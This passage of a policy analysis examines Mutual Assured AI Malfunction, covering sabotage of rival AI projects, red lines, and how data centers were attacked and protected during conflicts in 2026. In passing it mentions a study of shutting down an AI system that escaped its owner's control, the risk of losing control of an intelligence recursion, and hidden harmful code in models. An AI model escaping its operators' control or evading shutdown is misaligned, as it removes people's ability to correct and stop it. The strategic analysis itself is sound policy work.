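2. Secret sabotage, such as degrading a training run
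3. Open cyberattacks on data centers
4. Physical attacks on data centers and the power systems that feed them
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI

A government that starts with mild measures gives its rival a chance to back down. It also finds out whether they work before trying harsher ones, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence.

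Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add several measures to keep the arrangement stable. Companies would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would agree in advance on the steps of escalation and discuss which AI projects they consider intolerable. They would also let each other verify what their data centers are doing, for example through AI-assisted inspections. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that a minimal version needs no treaty, but that more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

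### Attacking before the feared event

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) imitates Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAD, a country retaliates after an attack to punish the attacker, whereas under MAIM it disables a rival's project before the rival has superintelligence. Strategists call this mainly deterrence by denial, because the rival is supposed to give up when it expects to fail.

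This difference answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can usually tell who fired a nuclear missile but may not know who sabotaged a data center. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works even if the victim never identifies the saboteur, because the project fails either way.

Mazarr objects that MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by doing so. Destroying a training campus would not disable the victim's missiles, so the victim could still retaliate with everything it had.

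Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That precedent is less encouraging than they suggest, because the strikes of June 2025 did not settle the dispute over the program and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

### Four premises

MAIM would restrain the United States and China if four things were true:

1. Each would find a rival's lead in superintelligence intolerable.
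2. Each could see such a lead coming.
3. Each could stop it at a cost it was willing to bear.
4. Knowing all this, each would hold back.

Delaney has put rough numbers on a similar argument in which China is the country that is behind. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack and, if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgments, but even raising both of the later figures to 80% would make the total only 45%, because an argument with several uncertain steps can easily fail even if each step is more likely than not.

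### Whether a lead would be intolerable

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists to develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond to them. They focus on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A country that achieved this might quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. It might also lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to object.

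Critics doubt that the gap would become so large. Wildeford and Delaney observed in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal American model weights. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant weapon design would need testing and production, which could take years.

The importance of a six-month lead depends on the speed of progress, so both sides can point to the same lead. A country six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if AI's abilities double every year, and 64 times as capable if they double every month. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the early stages of such an acceleration may already be visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering.

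Leaders also have to believe in the danger before they act on it. Wildeford and Delaney think governments might not be confident enough to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology projects and prepare ways to disrupt them, and need little extra reason to include AI. That is a good answer for milder forms of sabotage. But the decision to order a missile strike on American soil would belong to political leaders, and it would take far more conviction than planning a cyberattack.

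### Red lines when progress is gradual

A red line is an act that a government has said it will not tolerate. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. AI progress has no comparable event, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, which Hendrycks has described as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects it to take months, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it. MIRI objects that it might take only days or weeks. A line so close to the feared outcome also leaves little room for error. Fully automated software development may be acceptable under this red line, and the same systems might be converted to AI research very quickly.

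Arithmetic supports the worry about timing. Suppose AI systems do part of a company's research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. When the AI does half of the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. A foreign spy who learned that the share had risen from 90% to 99% might see only a small step, but research would have sped up another tenfold. Real research would speed up less, because experiments also take time on scarce chips.

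Moving the line earlier, to the abilities that would make a recursion possible, brings other problems. MIRI notes that a model trained to be better at programming will probably become better at AI research too, so the line would have to cover much ordinary development. A foreign government would also have to judge these abilities from outside, when even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and often find ways to make a finished model more capable.

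Inspections could help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a country cannot threaten to punish AI development it cannot see, and it could see that development only after the threat had secured inspections. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look more like blackmail than self-defense.

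Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. They add that governments can clarify their limits through talks, or, if those fail, through small acts of sabotage that show a limit has been passed.

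The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. A government that blacks out an American city knows what it has done, as does everyone living there, and only the American response is uncertain. With AI, the rival may not know whether the forbidden act has taken place. A vague threat can discourage a visible act, but it does little to help a government decide whether a hidden one has happened. Sabotage is also unreliable as a message, since the victim may blame a fault or a different country.

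MIRI would draw the lines much earlier, around the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers, which are both far easier to observe than research inside a laboratory. But such a rule would also delay useful AI. By late 2026, a rule on data centers would have had to permit campuses of around 1,000 megawatts or require their owners to close them. Limiting the size of each site would not be enough, because companies can train one model across many sites.

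### Projects that survive an attack

Sabotage can fail to stop a project even when it succeeds technically. MIRI points out that engineers watch a model's performance closely during training and can restore a copy saved before the interference began. Software that destroys hardware would have to reach many kinds of machine run by different companies, and operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it.

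Cutting the electricity may not stop a data center either. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether the American government could quickly shut down an AI system that had escaped its owner's control. They found that on-site backup power kept data centers running when the grid connection failed in two recent events. They also warned that officials might struggle to find where the system was running. A foreign saboteur would face similar difficulties, though a campus without much backup power would be easier to stop.

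Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined government to spread its AI training over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt it could bury frontier data centers, because they are too large and give off too much heat. A buried data center would at least be hard to conceal, because one using 1,000 megawatts would still have to release about that much heat at the surface. Dispersal is more practical because each site can be smaller and look like an ordinary cloud data center.

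Hendrycks and Khoja's better argument concerns the supply of chips, which they think powerful states could block for months or years. The effect depends on when this happens and how the victim responds. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, doubles this every nine months, and will be able to build superintelligence when it has 400. Without interference, it will get there in 18 months. The table shows how far three attacks made today would delay it. In the last column, the government responds by tripling the superintelligence project's share of the country's compute.

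| What the attacker destroys | Delay if the project keeps its usual share | Delay if the project gets three times its share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed compute | 3 months | None, finishes 8 months early |
| 90% of future chip deliveries | 27 months | 1 month |
| Both | 30 months | 16 months |

Destroying nearly all of the country's data centers achieves very little in this example, because most of the compute the project needs does not exist yet. Cutting off new chips achieves much more. But the government can cancel most of the benefit by taking chips from other users, and a weak attack could even speed the project up by persuading the government to prioritize it. The government could have prioritized the project without being attacked, but it would have had less reason to.

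The example makes recovery look easy because it assumes that the country can keep building and powering new data centers during a conflict, and that the surviving fabs keep expanding as fast as before. An attacker that kept destroying new data centers as they opened could cause longer delays, but it would be fighting a long war. Better algorithms, however, would shorten every delay in the table by reducing the compute that the project needed.

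Attacks on the chip supply also work best early, when there is the least evidence to justify them. Eighteen months before a rival finishes its project, nobody may know how close it is. The evidence might be much stronger three months before, but by then the chips the project needs would already have left the fabs.

A saboteur might gain more by damaging trust in AI than by damaging equipment. Delaney suggests that China could hide harmful code in American models, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use its own AI for military work, even if its data centers were all intact.

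All this makes a permanent halt very unlikely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider deterrence a promising alternative to racing, also expect it to slow AI development rather than end it. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence only for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. That could be enough time, provided the governments were still willing to negotiate after attacking each other.

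### Retaliation by a nuclear power

Cyberattacks and missile strikes on AI sites could bring retaliation, so a country may be able to deter such attacks by threatening to strike back. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

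A rough calculation shows how little an attack can add to the risk of nuclear war and still make sense. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance of American domination and consider nuclear war twice as bad. If bombing data centers would reduce that chance to 20%, the attack makes sense only if it adds less than five percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. A cyberattack that would reduce it only to 29% must add less than half a point.

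The escalation ladder has a serious weakness, because the measures a government could safely use may not delay the rival for long, and those that might delay it for years could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will be left, which they call dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country trying to dominate the world through superintelligence is the real aggressor, and that sabotage in response is self-defense. They expect other governments to accept this as they come to understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. International law currently gives this argument little support. More importantly, the sabotaged country would decide whether to retaliate, and it might disagree with the attacker about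 who started the conflict.

Leaders have taken nuclear risks before when they thought the stakes were high enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and describes such a gamble as especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less extraordinary if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, though, MAIM would already have failed to keep the peace.

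Mazarr fears that both governments would watch each other's AI projects with near-paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. A country might also hurry to finish a superintelligence before its rival struck, since the system might be able to block the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least offers talks, inspections and gradual steps. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the danger, but the talks and inspections could go ahead without the threats. The threats would require both countries to prepare attacks, and a government that discovered its rival's preparations might think an attack was coming.

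### Whether a threatened country would hold back

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a country loses about as much by stopping its own AI project as by having it sabotaged. It has no superintelligence either way, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a country and the project costs 10. If stopping brings nothing, the country should continue unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of success. If stopping would persuade the rival to stop too, and the shared pause is worth 30, the country should stop once that chance exceeds 60%. The threat therefore works much better as part of a bargain. Delaney likewise thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China accepted limits on its own AI. If China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, it would be more likely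 to provoke a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even if a country kept racing despite the threat of sabotage. The threat might steer it away from the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused both talks and inspections, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions. These effects would help rivals slow and observe a race, which is useful, but much less so than preventing one.

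The United States could also reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, strengthen its data centers and hide the state of its AI. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. Other critics want to protect the AI industry without racing to develop AI. For instance, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the industry harder to disrupt.

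Domestic politics could also prevent restraint. MIRI notes that private companies lead AI development, so a government can allow a race by doing nothing, and may fear that any intervention will make it fall behind. An American president who made concessions under a Chinese threat could look weak, even if the deal was good. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" with little result, so Washington might wrongly dismiss a serious one as a bluff.

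### What the strikes of 2026 add

The attacks of 2026 support part of the third premise. Yandex's losses suggest that a country with few AI sites and no legal source of new chips is vulnerable to the kind of attack MAIM would involve. The attacks provide much less evidence about the United States, which has dozens of large sites and can buy new chips.

Attacks on data centers have weakened one objection to the proposal. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that launching missiles at data centers seemed unacceptable, but several countries have since attacked data centers. Norms changed quickly, as Hendrycks and Khoja had predicted norms about AI would, but for a different reason. The attackers were already at war, and none said it was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

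The strikes are therefore almost no evidence for or against the first two premises. Iran and Russia did not have to decide whether a rival's lead in AI was intolerable, or recognize an intelligence recursion from outside, to choose their targets.

Losing its own data centers did not restrain Russia, which is mild evidence against the fourth premise. But neither Russia nor Ukraine had offered to spare data centers in return for restraint over AI.

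Ukraine's strikes also show that a nuclear power may not use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on its data centers. But Russia was not close to leading the AI race. An American president who lost a project expected to decide the balance of power would have a much stronger reason to escalate, and a Chinese leader planning the attack would have no precedent to help predict the response.

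## Protecting AI infrastructure and what protection does to deterrence

MAIM relies on each country being able to attack its rival's AI sites. Governments whose data centers were attacked in 2026 have tried to make them harder to destroy and easier to replace. Protection reduces what an attacker can gain, but it may also alarm a rival that was counting on being able to attack.

### What each kind of protection stops and costs

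Before the war with Iran, data center owners prepared mainly for cyberattacks, according to Ginger Matchett, an Atlantic Council analyst quoted by Egypt Independent. Brian Levine, a former Justice Department prosecutor, says in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that a data center can do very little about a bomb from a fighter jet. That is true of most single buildings, but an owner with several sites has more options.

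| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defense | Some drones and missiles | Sites out of range, and every site once interceptors run out | About $1.1 billion for a Patriot battery with missiles |
| Nets, walls and concrete | Fragments and nearby explosions | Direct hits | Much less than burial |
| Burial | Most direct hits | Cooling equipment and power lines at the surface | About three times the usual cost, for a substation |
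| More sites | Losing everything in one attack | Each individual site | Extra land, staff, permits and network links |
| Spare equipment | Long waits for replacements | The original equipment | $2.6 billion for a tenth of the servers on a one-gigawatt campus |
| Copies elsewhere | Permanent loss of data and model weights | Computing capacity | Small for a finished model |

The Patriot figure is a 2022 CSIS estimate. The burial figure comes from Stubbe and colleagues' work on Ukraine, and the server figure follows from Epoch AI's cost model.

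A Patriot battery would add less than 3% to the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt campus. Supply is the harder problem, because interceptors are already scarce and data centers would compete with cities, power plants and air bases for the same batteries. Each interceptor also costs around $4 million, while an attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. Guns and jammers are cheaper ways to stop drones, but they cannot stop ballistic missiles. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that new data center hubs will change defense planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

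Burial is expensive, but it raises the cost of a data center proportionally less than that of a substation, because the servers cost the same above or below ground. If burial tripled the cost of the land, buildings and utilities, a one-gigawatt campus would cost $62 billion instead of $38 billion. An attacker could still shut the campus down by destroying the chillers on the surface, but new chillers are usually much easier to obtain than tens of thousands of AI chips.

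Spreading a training run over distant sites seems to slow it only slightly. In Epoch AI's hypothetical network of 23 data centers, exchanging results adds at most 5% to the training time, or about five days to a 100-day run. If the sites are equal and an attack destroys one on day 60, the other 22 could do the remaining 40 days' work in about 42 days. The delay would be about two days, compared with at least a month in the earlier example of a destroyed campus.

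If the sites trained as separate groups, as in the Google team's method, the loss of one would not force the others to wait while engineers removed it from the network. But dispersal makes air defense harder, because a battery that covers one campus cannot cover 23 data centers spread across the eastern United States.

Spare transformers are probably the best bargain. A large one costs millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of a campus, and a suitable spare can prevent a wait of a year or more. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that a shortage of copper or transformer steel slows both civilian and military computing, so a country might also want to stockpile materials. Spare AI chips are a worse investment because they lose value as newer chips overtake them. A company could use them in the meantime for work that it can drop in an emergency.

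Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an incomplete defense may be worth little because an attacker can target the remaining weak points. For example, a buried data center might still depend on one open-air substation. Mueller adds that owners pay most of the cost in advance, whether or not an attack comes, and that private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. Waiting for a warning is a poor alternative. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States could move its B-1 bombers out of Britain in October 2026, but nobody can move a data center when a threat appears.

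### Ukraine's data abroad and Russia's at home

A week before the 2022 invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that government data could move to commercial cloud services, and much of it went abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. But the Atlantic Council (2026) points out that Ukraine then depended on network links that Russia could disrupt. If those links fail, a ministry cannot use its records, so a government needs a local copy as well as one abroad.

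Since 2015, Russian law has required companies to keep citizens' personal data on servers inside Russia. The security rationale is that a foreign government could cut off data stored on its territory or force a company to hand it over. Encryption could keep the data secret but not guarantee access to it. Russia is large enough to put backups in eastern Siberia, far from Ukraine, but a small country with the same rule would have nowhere safe to put them.

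President Putin has responded to the Ukrainian strikes with a decree that obliges owners of private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity to keep the country's IT infrastructure running (Stan, 2026, *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească*). The Moscow Times estimated that the damaged sites held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity. If a tenth of all capacity had been free, the shortfall would have been about 1%.

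That calculation makes the decree, which covers only private data centers, look more effective than it is. Ordinary servers could keep a taxi app running but could not do the work of Yandex's supercomputers. The reserve might also already be in use when the next strike came.

The Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud, AI becomes target* argues that global cloud companies can shift work between regions fairly quickly, but lose this advantage when governments have built classified systems deeply into commercial ones. The military services an enemy most wants to stop may therefore be the slowest to recover.

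### How governments, companies and insurers responded in the Gulf

The UAE is redesigning its largest AI project because of the Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people. The original plan was for a five-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. The project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering several kinds of protection:

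- interceptors and electronic jamming against drones and missiles
- blast-resistant concrete, with extra backup power and cooling
- underground buildings
- sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data

The first phase, Stargate UAE, is still going ahead at the original site with some added protection. It will cost $30 billion and draw one gigawatt. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the site.

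Dispersal would limit the damage from any one strike, but every part of the UAE is within range of Iranian missiles. The country's mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so a site there would have better cover but less warning. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the project's cost or schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

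Companies have reacted differently. The London developer Pure Data Centre Group paused all its Middle East investments after the war damaged one of its sites, according to AI Directory's *Pure Data Centre Group pauses Middle East investments after attack damage*. G42 said its "conviction has only deepened", The Next Web reports. OpenAI says it is making good progress in the UAE, though it has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that AI companies find it hard to leave the region because Gulf investors have become an important source of money.

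Some American commentators have called for moving AI work out of the Gulf. Soliman (2026) disputes this in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*. In March, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors and analysts expected a less drastic shift, in which businesses would store data in more places, with Europe gaining, and the UAE would remain active but perhaps build some data centers abroad.

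The risk has outlasted the first attacks. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that no cloud company can reasonably promise its Gulf customers that the disruptions will not recur, and that the sites are becoming more expensive to insure.

Insurance pays for destroyed servers but does not speed up their replacement. It could still encourage protection if insurers charged less for safer sites. Insuring the $30 billion first phase of the UAE project would cost $300 million a year at a hypothetical annual premium of 1%. Halving that premium for a well-protected site would save the owner $150 million a year, which could go toward the cost of protection.

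### The case for making attacks pointless

If an attack would achieve little, a government has less reason to order it. Suppose a strike on a rival's AI sites would bring the attacker 10 units of harm through retaliation and lost trade, and each month it delays the rival is worth 2 units to the attacker. A six-month delay is worth 12, so the attacker gains more than it loses. If the rival spreads out its sites and stores spare equipment, the same strike might cause a delay of only two months, which is worth 4, and the attacker should hold back.

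Mueller notes that making an attack less likely to succeed will not deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying. In the example, a cyberattack with a cost of only 1 would be worthwhile even if it caused a delay of just one month. Resilience is therefore better at discouraging missile strikes than cyberattacks.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy applies this reasoning to the United States. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a disaster during the race to AGI and keep American leaders' options open, however the race turns out. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down.

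One part of the strategy, making the AI industry resilient, gives China less reason to attack the United States. The other part is good defenses against AI-enabled weapons. With those, a Chinese lead would be less frightening, so the United States would have less reason to attack China.

Mazarr calls a similar proposal Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important element is resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending AI sites. The model is the secure second strike of the Cold War, when neither superpower could escape retaliation by attacking first. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries.

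Both proposals work best if AI changes the balance of power gradually, as Mazarr expects. In that case, a country can recover after surviving an attack or falling six months behind. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's review of the Rideout strategy, objects that resilience may not help if a rival's AI improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. The reviewer also doubts Frelinger and Mueller's description of the strategy as relatively low-cost, because dispersal and duplication could slow American AI development.

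### The argument behind the 1972 missile defense treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited their defenses against nuclear missiles. Even purely defensive weapons can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each able to stop one missile. They would make little difference against an attack by 1,000 missiles. But if the country struck first and destroyed 900 of them, it could stop all of the remaining 100. Each side would also have an incentive to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses.

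The treaty originally let each country defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area, and the United States chose a missile field. Defending missiles helps a country retaliate after an attack, whereas defending all its cities would remove its fear of retaliation. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

The same distinction applies to data centers. Protecting those that help run air defenses or military communications makes a surprise attack less rewarding, so it should make a crisis safer. Protecting commercial sites leaves a rival with fewer valuable targets to threaten in retaliation, but it is unlikely to make a government feel safe enough to start a war, because its cities would still be exposed to nuclear weapons.

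Protection could have a large effect on the AI race by weakening deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage. If a country buries its training sites and disperses its chips, it can race ahead with less fear of sabotage, and its rival loses a way to stop it. The rival might then attack before these protections are in place.

Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that a rival's AI project will become an intolerable threat, which would mean a loss of 100 for the government. Attacking the project would remove the threat but mean a loss of 10.

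- **If the site will stay exposed**, the government can wait and attack only if the threat appears. Its expected cost is 20% of 10, or 2.
- **If the rival will finish burying the site next year**, waiting means accepting a 20% chance of losing 100, an expected cost of 20. Attacking now costs only 10, so the government attacks.

With a 5% chance of an intolerable threat, the expected loss from waiting would be only 5, even if the site were about to become invulnerable. The government would leave the site alone and could no longer attack it once the protection was finished. In this example, protection prevents an attack if the government puts the chance of an intolerable threat below 10% and provokes one if it puts the chance higher. If an attack would remove only half the danger, the threshold rises to 20%.

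The example assumes that the government would recognize the threat in time to attack an exposed site. If the government doubted this, it might attack early even if the site were not being buried, so leaving the site exposed would not reliably prevent an attack.

The argument for resilience is strongest when rivals only moderately fear each other's AI and protection is in place before a project looks dangerous. The opposing argument is strongest when a government already fears that its rival is about to pull far ahead and sees sabotage as its last chance.

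Protective measures also differ in how much time they give a rival to react. A company can copy model weights to another country in hours, and a spare power transformer in a warehouse attracts little attention. Burying an existing campus could take years, and a rival would see the digging by satellite. Building a new campus with protection included is less provocative, because the campus holds no chips during construction.

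Concealment is the most troubling measure on Mazarr's list. Mazarr wants both countries to be well informed about each other's AI, but hidden data centers would make that harder and could suggest that their owner was planning a sudden breakthrough. The anonymous review warns that Beijing could interpret even ordinary hardening this way. Dispersing data centers across visible sites would reduce the damage from an attack without hiding them from the rival.

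Mueller points out that a country cannot both protect its AI sites as fully as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. But Mueller considers many resilience measures harmless to other countries, since a spare transformer or a backup cannot be used to attack anyone. Mueller also notes that the American AI industry is so large and has so much duplication that the United States would struggle to make it vulnerable enough to reassure China even if it tried. If that is right, backups and spare equipment would take away little leverage that China can count on now. They would also protect the United States from accidents and smaller attackers, so they are worth having even if China ignores them.

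### Building away from cities

Data centers need good supplies of power and water, so they are usually near urban areas, where an attack puts more people at risk. Building them in remote places, as MAIM's proponents recommend, would spare civilians. It could also make an attack easier to order, because a leader who would not risk killing thousands of people in a city might destroy an isolated campus at night. Mueller observes that placing valuable sites near civilians can strengthen deterrence, because an attack there would seem more likely to escalate the conflict.

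The attacks of 2026 suggest that nearby civilians provide little protection. In September, Russia struck Kyiv office buildings that contained data centers. International law also forbids governments from using civilians to shield military sites. UNIDIR leaves open whether a state's duty to keep civilians away from military targets requires it to physically separate military and civilian data centers.

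The case for a remote site is therefore strong for a campus doing military work. A remote site would certainly reduce the danger to civilians, and it is doubtful that a city location would deter an attack. The case is less clear for a training campus with no military customers, because a rival might see a strike on it as a limited act that would not lead to war. The owner's government could try to correct that impression by announcing how it would respond to a strike. But if it drew an exact red line, the rival might conclude that anything just short of it was safe, including sabotage of the power line to the campus.
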